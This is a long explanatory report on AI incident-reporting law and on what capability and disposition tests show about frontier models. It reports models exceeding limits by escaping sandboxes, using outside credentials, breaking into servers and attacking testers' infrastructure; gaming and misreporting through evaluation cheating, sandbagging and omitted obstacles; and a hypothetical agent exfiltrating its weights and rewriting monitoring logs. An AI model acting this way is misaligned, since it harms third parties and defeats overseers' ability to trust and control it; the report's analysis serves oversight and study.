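Earlier versions of SB 53 were broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. One limited certain incidents to those that result in harm. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

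Requiring actual harm means that a developer must know about the harm, as well as the incident, before it has to report. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may find out within an hour. But under this heading, it has nothing to report until the theft leads to death or injury, and it may never learn of that because the thieves are unlikely to disclose how they used the weights.

A catastrophic risk must by definition be foreseeable, so on a literal reading, a disaster that nobody could have foreseen isn't the materialisation of one. A developer could therefore argue that it needn't report such a disaster. A court would probably resist that argument, and many such disasters would count as a loss of control anyway.

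None of the three states would require a report about the agent that left its test network on 14 March and broke into another company's server. The agent injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and did not deceive its developer. The break-in at Hugging Face also fell outside SB 53's reporting rule.

Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm, and it may be the hardest to apply. An agent that deletes part of a log could be hiding something or freeing up disk space. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to have procedures for distinguishing technical bugs from critical safety incidents in time to meet New York's deadline. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI took months to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Before reporting, a developer needs some basis for thinking that the model deceived it, but not a full explanation.

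### When the time starts to run

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but doesn't define "discovering". The Assembly committee's synopsis instead describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, which would be much harsher. If an incident sat unnoticed in stored logs for half a year, as one of Anthropic's did, that deadline would pass months before anyone found it.

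In ordinary English, people discover something when they become aware of it, so this would require actual knowledge. But a state could cite *Merck* and argue that a developer discovers an incident as soon as a diligent developer would have discovered it. The developer would answer that *Merck* was about investors bringing a lawsuit, and that nobody can report an incident they haven't noticed. The developer probably has the better argument, since the legislature could have written "discovered or should have discovered".

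The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period runs from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger combines two standards from the common law. The developer must actually learn the facts, so evidence it could have found but didn't isn't enough. Once it has learned them, the test is what a reasonable person would believe, so the developer can't gain time by declining to draw the obvious conclusion.

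The word "or" leaves unclear whether the 72 hours start when the developer makes a determination or when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief. A developer that learned such facts on Monday and made its formal determination three weeks later could claim to be on time if it reported within 72 hours of the determination. That reading would make the reference to reasonable belief nearly useless, because a company will usually have grounds for belief before it makes a determination. A court would therefore probably apply whichever date came first. Illinois avoided the problem by starting its 72 hours only when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief.

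All three states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that "discovers" that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This deadline applies only if the developer has discovered the danger as well as the incident. A developer that knows its model has escaped, but not that the model is interfering with a hospital, may not have triggered it.

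Developers have some reason to report a suspected incident early, even if they aren't sure what happened. They can amend the report if they learn more, and the states exempt incident reports from public records requests.

The laws don't settle whose learning counts. Suppose one engineer knows that a model altered its logs, and another knows that it was doing real work at the time, not being tested. Together, these facts might support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred. New York's wording seems fairly compatible with combining them, because the duty depends only on what facts the developer learned, not on whether anyone drew the conclusion. But courts that reject collective knowledge would look for one person who knew enough.

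California and Illinois make it harder for senior managers to remain ignorant. Large developers there must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and violations. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

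### False statements about risk

All three states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. An exception covers statements that were "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

The exception applies only if the statement was made in good faith, which depends on what the speaker believed, and was reasonable, which depends on whether the speaker had adequate grounds. If a developer announces that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, and sincerely believes this but has hardly tested the model, the statement may be in good faith but isn't reasonable. If the developer ran thorough tests that missed the capability, it has a good defence even though the statement was false.

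New York's rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is in one way stricter than the version it replaced, because it drops the word "knowingly". The old text prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions, so the state would have had to prove knowledge. The new text leaves open whether the state must prove that a developer was careless or dishonest, or the developer must prove that it was neither. But it no longer expressly covers omissions, though leaving out an important fact can make the rest of a statement misleading.

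The amendment is better known for reducing penalties. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later violation at most $3 million, down from $30 million. These are small sums for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a finding that a false statement was unreasonable may hurt the developer more in a later lawsuit than the fine does.

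### The European Union

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can quite easily know how many operations it used. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known" that it will.

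Suppose a company decides on 1 September to train a model using 3 × 10^25 operations, starts in October and crosses the threshold in November. It knows on 1 September that the model will qualify, so its notification is due by 15 September. The Act's preamble explains that developers must plan and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. A model below the threshold can still qualify if tests show that it matches the most advanced models, but it is harder to establish that its developer knew it would.

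Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. It therefore has a duty to investigate the model's risks, whereas the American laws leave that mostly to the developer's own framework. A European provider that ran no serious tests couldn't use its lack of evidence of danger as an excuse.

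Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance, sets specific deadlines, which start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines also apply when the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the incident.

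These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough, the Commission does not have to prove that anyone at the company knew of the breach.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and matters to a frontier developer mainly when someone builds its model into one. The system's provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. For deaths, suspicion of a link is enough, and the limit is ten days. Where the Act counts from when a business using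 the system becomes aware, the deadline may start running before the provider has heard about the incident. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have moved to postpone the underlying rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### The duties compared

| Law and duty | Trigger | Standard of knowledge | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
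|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incident report | Discovering a critical safety incident | Undefined, probably actual knowledge | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, incident report | A determination, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Actual knowledge of the facts, with an objective test of what they imply | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
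| Illinois, incident report | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Same as New York's reasonable-belief test | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| All three states, emergencies | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Undefined, probably actual knowledge | 24 hours | As for each state's incident reports |
| All three states, public statements | Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | No express requirement of knowledge; exempt if in good faith and reasonable | None | As for each state's incident reports |
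| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model meets the systemic-risk condition, or it becomes known that it will | Knowledge of the model or of plans for it | Two weeks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the model | Awareness of the model's involvement, including reasonable suspicion | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
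| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood, with an outer limit based on awareness | Immediately, and at most 15 days in ordinary cases | Set by member states |

Under each of the American state laws, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties for late reports and false statements. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026) expressly gives private individuals no right to sue under New York's act, and the Illinois law gives them none either.

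### A flag on day 0

Suppose in March 2027 a large developer is using one of its released models as an agent on its own computers. The agent copies the model's weights to an outside server, then rewrites the monitoring log to hide the transfer. An automated monitor flags "possible concealed transfer" on day 0. An engineer reads the flag and the transcript on day 3. On day 10, a team concludes that the model deceived the company to evade its monitoring, and that an unguarded copy of the weights materially increases catastrophic risk.

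In the American states, copying the weights isn't reportable in itself because nobody has been hurt, but the deception makes it a critical safety incident. In Europe, the Code of Practice treats a model copying its own weights to an outside server as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer has five days to report. Article 73 doesn't apply, because the agent isn't part of a high-risk system.

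The report is due on a different day depending on which event starts the time running:

| Deadline | If time starts on day 0 | If time starts on day 3 | If time starts on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Day 15 | Day 18 | Day 25 |
| New York and Illinois | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 13 |
| EU Code of Practice | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 15 |

Day 0 is the least likely starting point under all of these laws. On their natural reading, a person has to learn or discover something, and on day 0 only software has processed the transcript. In New York, starting on day 0 would also mean that the deadline ran out just as the engineer opened the flag. A regulator could still argue that a reliable alarm counts as the company's knowledge even if nobody has read it, but that question is unsettled.

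In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours most likely start on day 3 if the transcript shows what the agent sent. The engineer then has facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the model stole its weights and covered this up. The report would be due on day 6, four days before the team reaches its conclusion. But if the transcript shows only that a large file left the network, and a colleague matches the file to the weights on day 5, the 72 hours more plausibly start on day 5 and the report would be due on day 8. In New York, the developer could try to rely on its determination on day 10, but that argument depends on the weak reading of "or".

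The discovery date is less certain under California law. The state could argue that the developer discovered the incident on day 3, when the engineer saw what had happened, even though nobody had yet applied the legal label. The developer could argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only on day 10, because the label depends on judgments about deception and risk that the engineer hadn't made. A report by day 18 would be on time either way.

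Under the Code of Practice, the reporting period probably also starts on day 3, because by then the engineer knew that the model was involved and had good reason to suspect a breach. The developer would have to send the European authorities a first report by day 8.

If the 72 hours start only when the team reaches its conclusion, a company gains by investigating slowly. The reasonable-belief standard removes much of that advantage, but a company still gains by leaving flags unread, because the 72 hours don't start until somebody learns the facts. A developer whose engineer opened the flag on day 30 would have until day 33. The doctrine of wilful blindness might cover managers who deliberately avoid reading flags, but not those who hired too few people to read them. New York's new oversight office has broad power to make rules, and could require developers to review serious flags within a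 set time.

Suppose also that on day 5 the company releases a new version of the model and publishes a system card stating that it has seen no attempt by its models to evade monitoring. The person who wrote this has never spoken to the engineer. The statement is false and concerns catastrophic risk, so the company must rely on the exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The writer believed the statement, but the laws don't specify whose good faith counts, and the state would argue that the company already knew what its engineer knew. Even if only the writer's belief matters, it must have been reasonable. A writer who asked the monitoring team about open flags the day before publication has a much better case than one who copied the sentence from the last system card.

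## What capability tests establish

When a developer states in a system card what its model can or can't do, it usually relies on capability tests. Claims that a model can do something tend to be better supported than claims that it can't, since a model may fail only because its testers gave it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts.

### How testers build and score a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its testing method in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers first work out how an ability could lead to harm, for example how coding skill could help someone attack critical infrastructure. They then look for a threshold, a level of ability that would remove an obstacle that now holds attackers back. Ideally they decide in advance which scores would put a model above it. Testing directly for the ability to cause large-scale harm would be dangerous,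 so they give the model substitute tasks and ask experts whether these are a fair stand-in.

In cybersecurity the usual substitute is a capture-the-flag task. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a target system, and the model has to break in to read it. They connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. A program can check the flag, so scoring is easy. For longer written answers, experts write a marking scheme and a second model applies it. Testers first compare the second model's marks with those of human experts. They also give the tasks to people or to older models, because a score of 60% means little without a comparison.

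Biology is harder to test, because the test has to measure how much the model helps a person. Anthropic ran such a trial on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The trial is fairly good evidence that the model helps, but weaker evidence that the help falls short of what an attacker would need, since a determined group could work for far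 more than 16 hours.

### Why failure proves little

Elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, can involve rewriting the instructions, adjusting settings, adding tools, training the model further on similar tasks, or getting past its safeguards. The scaffold alone can make a large difference. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to about eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equal to about 40. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. An honest tester could therefore have placed the same model below the eight-hour mark or above the 40-hour mark.

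Sometimes a model fails because it picks the wrong approach. Anthropic gave several models a collection of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising bugs. Anthropic guesses from a few transcripts that Sonnet had recognised those bugs as the best candidates but lacked the skill to exploit them, and that without them it explored others it could exploit.

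Test results also depend on how much money the tester spends on running the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), when performance was still improving. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test did not show what it could do to the industrial equipment. AISI later tested a stronger version, the one that Anthropic's partners received, and it completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts.

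The result of a good test can also go out of date, because people build better tools for a model after its release. By the UK AI Security Institute's measurements, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a set of software problems by almost 40% over a basic scaffold, with no change to the models' weights. A finding that a model can't do something therefore applies to the version tested, with the tools available at the time.

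A more troubling possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. By late 2025 AISI had found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did it unprompted. Anthropic looked for it in 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests on Mythos Preview. Another Claude model scored the transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and a researcher reviewed the 20 that looked most suspicious. One was a real case, in which the model found the answers to a task, considered several submissions based on them, and chose a lower-scoring one that would look less suspicious. In four other transcripts, the model scored lower because it had found a way to cheat and declined to use it.

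Developers can better address refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual safeguards. Anthropic did this for biology and reported the highest score that any version achieved on each automated test.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task on 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will miss the ability 98% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

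1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 18% in ten attempts, 87% in 100, and 95% in 149. Scores also depend on how testers count. AISI reports a model's average success on a single attempt, whereas OpenAI counts one of its simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. This model would score 2% by AISI's method and 28% by OpenAI's.

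Failures can also help estimate how high a model's true success rate could be. AISI usually repeats each task ten times. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in 20. After 100 straight failures, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 3%.

The formula overstates how much later attempts add, because attempts by the same model are often alike and may repeat the same wrong guess. Testers can reduce this repetition by starting each run in a different place. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) pointed each copy of the model at a different file. They ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. One of those runs, which cost less than $50, found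 a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash the machine remotely. Nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, and a team that stopped after ten would probably have missed it.

How much a 2% success rate matters depends on the attacker. Software can automatically confirm many flaws of the kind Carlini and colleagues looked for, so an attacker could run the model repeatedly and keep the result that works. But a 2% success rate would be of little use to someone who gets only one chance before the defenders notice.

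### How tests overstate ability

A success can mislead if the model was trained on the answer. Public tests often use old, published software flaws, and the training data may include discussions of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the model it released as GPT-6 Astra, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was worried that Astra had been trained on the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a previously unknown flaw.

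Testers can cause a similar problem by tuning their prompts and scaffold on the tasks they use for the final score. AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

Test tasks can also be easier than their real-world equivalents. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the browser ran without one of its main protective layers. The successes in these tests prove a narrower ability than "can hack a browser" or "can take over a company".

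Testers also have to decide what counts as success. ExploitGym, another test of attack-writing, gives a model two hours to exploit a particular flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 36 and 15. The lower number is the better measure of skill at exploiting a given flaw, while the higher one is probably better for judging whether the model can break in by any route.

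### Cheating

Models sometimes get the right answer by breaking the rules of the test, which can make the score nearly meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models.

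AISI studied the problem directly in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that the rules prohibit, or that is outside the scope of the task, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, which require hacking, but only of the designated target. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning where available, and labelled both the run and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then compared its labels with cases of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many it missed.

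All five models tried to cheat. Each made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and the monitor found attempts in these proportions:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. If it caught only four in five, the true rate for GPT-5.4 would be about 17.6%. Any remaining false alarms would inflate the measured rates, so calling them lower bounds depends on AISI having removed nearly all of the false alarms.

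When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal it either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases.

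AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated one. A developer that records only how many flags its model captured has much less reason to be confident in its scores, because a captured flag doesn't prove the ability being tested until someone checks how the model got it.

A model may fail a test and still show, in the transcript, an ability the test wasn't designed to measure. AISI once mistakenly gave a model an impossible task. The model scored nothing, but it wrote code, ran it on an outside service on the open internet, and used it to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert, and AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

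### What Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview

The evidence of Mythos Preview's hacking ability is about as strong as capability evidence gets. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working attacks. It also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning.

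Other testers got similar results. AISI found that the model solved 73% of its expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. On ExploitBench, the model exploited 21 of 41 flaws to run arbitrary code, while no other model using the same scaffold did this for any of them. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do any of this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic therefore learned of it by testing. By the time it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it had actual knowledge of the ability in the ordinary legal sense, because its employees had watched the attacks work.

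In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some people had thought the two models were level because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy for both models that neither had much room to do better.

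The index mostly measures skill at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI thought it was unclear how large the advance was in finding them. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and four false positives in curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

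So Anthropic knew what the model could do, but had weaker evidence of how much more it could do than models already on sale. A plaintiff might need to prove that difference if a hacker used the model and the developer argued that an older one would have worked just as well.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI was one of the developers that added safeguards in 2025 without proof of a dangerous ability. When it released ChatGPT agent that July, it treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which requires extra safeguards under its frontier AI framework, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had that capability.

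Anthropic was in a similar position with Mythos Preview. It found it "hard to be confident" about whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applied strong filters. But it concluded that the model couldn't give the help needed to make new and far deadlier weapons.

Anthropic used to rely on tests to rule out a model's ability to automate AI research, since a model that failed them presumably couldn't do the harder work of a researcher. Mythos Preview did too well on these tests for Anthropic to rule out the ability that way. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day didn't find it close to replacing senior researchers. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an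 even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic was less confident that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold than it had been about any earlier model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) provides a more dramatic example. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and kept testing. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had built a complete attack on a hardened browser, escaping its protections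 and running commands on the host computer. In the system card published with the model that month, OpenAI (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level.

Developers still sometimes conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic reached this conclusion in September 2026 about Claude Mythos 5.1's abilities relating to the most advanced biological and chemical weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, pointed out how much the conclusion depended on labour-intensive tests with human experts.

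### What "cannot rule out" concedes

In its 7 August statement, OpenAI did not concede any particular probability that Astra had Critical abilities, or that it knew Astra had them, since it had not reached that conclusion. A company can rule something out when it thinks the chance is small enough to ignore, so "cannot rule out" means only that the chance is above that level. If the company would ignore anything under 5%, the phrase fits a chance of 6% as well as one of 94%. The phrase alone doesn't satisfy the *Model Penal Code*'s test of awareness of a high probability.

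When a developer says it can't rule out that its model has some ability, its reasons matter more than its wording. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and runs a test that would reveal the ability 60% of the time if it were there. If the model fails, the chance falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, which is too high to ignore. With a test that would reveal the ability 90% of the time, the same failure would lower the chance to about 9%. A developer that used the first test can't rule out the ability because the test was weak, even though its only new evidence is against the model having the ability.

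OpenAI, by contrast, couldn't rule out the Critical level because Astra had done so well. If its testers privately thought in early August that Astra was very likely over the threshold, that belief could count as knowledge under the Code's rule, however cautious the public wording was. A plaintiff would look for messages and draft assessments that gave a probability.

A company that announces it can't rule out a danger shows that it knows of a risk, which is part of what a plaintiff must prove for recklessness. Pausing work and adding safeguards is then its best evidence that it didn't disregard that risk. The announcement also gives the company a reason to keep investigating, much as a suspicious sign does for an investor under *Merck*, so stopping its tests there would be hard to justify.

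OpenAI's experts must have watched Astra break out of the browser some time before 1 September. Under the usual American rule, the company knew what they learned at work from the day they learned it, not from the date of the later announcement, even if it took longer to decide that the result met its own definition of Critical.

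## What tests of a model's dispositions establish

OpenAI's experts watched Astra break out of a browser in a test where its task was to attack one. A customer who gives an agent an ordinary job wants to know whether it is disposed to do anything like that unasked. To test a disposition, developers give the model a normal task and an opportunity to misbehave, then see whether it misbehaves without being told to.

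### How developers set up the tests

Many of these tests take place in a simulated workplace. Testers invent an organisation, give the model a job there with files and software, and record whether it does anything improper. UK AISI has tested whether Claude models sabotage AI safety research when they are asked to help with it. It found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage spontaneously. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did, so a model can pass when it starts the work itself and still do badly when it takes over someone else's misconduct.

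Other tests add a temptation. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that closely resembles the case of the agent and the stray password. The model does a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox and put something outside it that would help the model finish the task. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehave far less often than earlier models did. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, where a gap in the sandbox and something useful outside it seldom occur together.

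Human testers can write only so many scenarios, so Anthropic also uses models as auditors. An investigator model sets up a situation and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model scores the transcript. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. Its companion page, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, explains that the model being tested worked on real sandboxed computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code, and that some scenarios began from real sessions that had led to worrying behaviour.

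The investigators and judges were Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. Letting a model mark its own conduct is an obvious weakness. The scores showed the same trends whichever model investigated, so Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. That is some reassurance, but comparing the two models' results wouldn't reveal a blind spot they share.

### Results for the newest models

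Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5. The set-up matches Siren's. Since recent models reach outside the sandbox much more often than 3% of the time, these figures presumably include only cases in which a model then used what it found there.

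Even if Anthropic had tested each model on 10,000 scenarios, the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be due to chance. The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance, so Mythos 5.2 does behave differently from Mythos 5 in this kind of situation.

Anthropic has seen Mythos 5.2 use outside credentials when the sandbox is weak and the credentials would help, so it has actual knowledge that the model sometimes does this. The 3.1% rate is the frequency of the behaviour, not the probability that the tendency exists. If a customer's agent did the same, Anthropic could argue about how foreseeable the particular harm was, but it could hardly claim that the behaviour surprised it. The finding probably extends to Claude Fable 5.2, the version on general sale, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model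 with different safeguards.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A customer who relies on an agent's report that a job is finished could lose a lot of money if the report omits such an obstacle. Because OpenAI now knows of the tendency, a customer harmed by it would not need to prove that the company should have looked harder.

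Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Instructions can make a large difference in Anthropic's tests too. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried telling the model about the sandbox and its rules, checking its actions before they ran, and giving it a way to report security gaps. Such measures cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by a factor of up to 25. They don't work equally well on every model. In tests on a graphical desktop, with prompts that discouraged gaming the tasks, Mythos Preview still gamed them at a rate of 3.8% and Opus 4.6 at a rate of 31.6%.

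A test of a model's dispositions measures the model together with its instructions and tools. If a developer tests its agent with careful instructions and a customer replaces them with two lines of their own, the developer's results may not apply to the customer's agent.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose a developer runs its agent through 1,000 tempting scenarios and the agent never uses the stray password. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

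(1 − p)ⁿ.

As with repeated failures in a capability test, the upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 1,000 trials, the limit is about 0.3%. If customers then use the agent ten million times in similar conditions, the clean result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 break-ins.

More testing helps, but slowly. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses would cause about 100 incidents in ten million uses, and a test of 1,000 runs would miss it 99% of the time. The developer would need about three million runs without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, which would be very expensive in an elaborate simulated workplace.

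The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If only one use in 1,000 involves a blocked task and a stray password, ten million uses include 10,000 such situations. The limit then falls from 30,000 break-ins to 30.

The four serious incidents in Anthropic's stored transcripts amount to about one in every 120 million transcripts. Anthropic reports that all four happened in tests built by the same partner, with instructions that wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. Very few of the other transcripts can have offered a comparable opportunity, so we can learn almost nothing from the overall rate about what Claude does when it gets one.

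AISI's testing of Mythos 5 in July 2026 is more informative because every run gave the model an opportunity to act outside the test's scope. AISI asked the model to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate in this set-up could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

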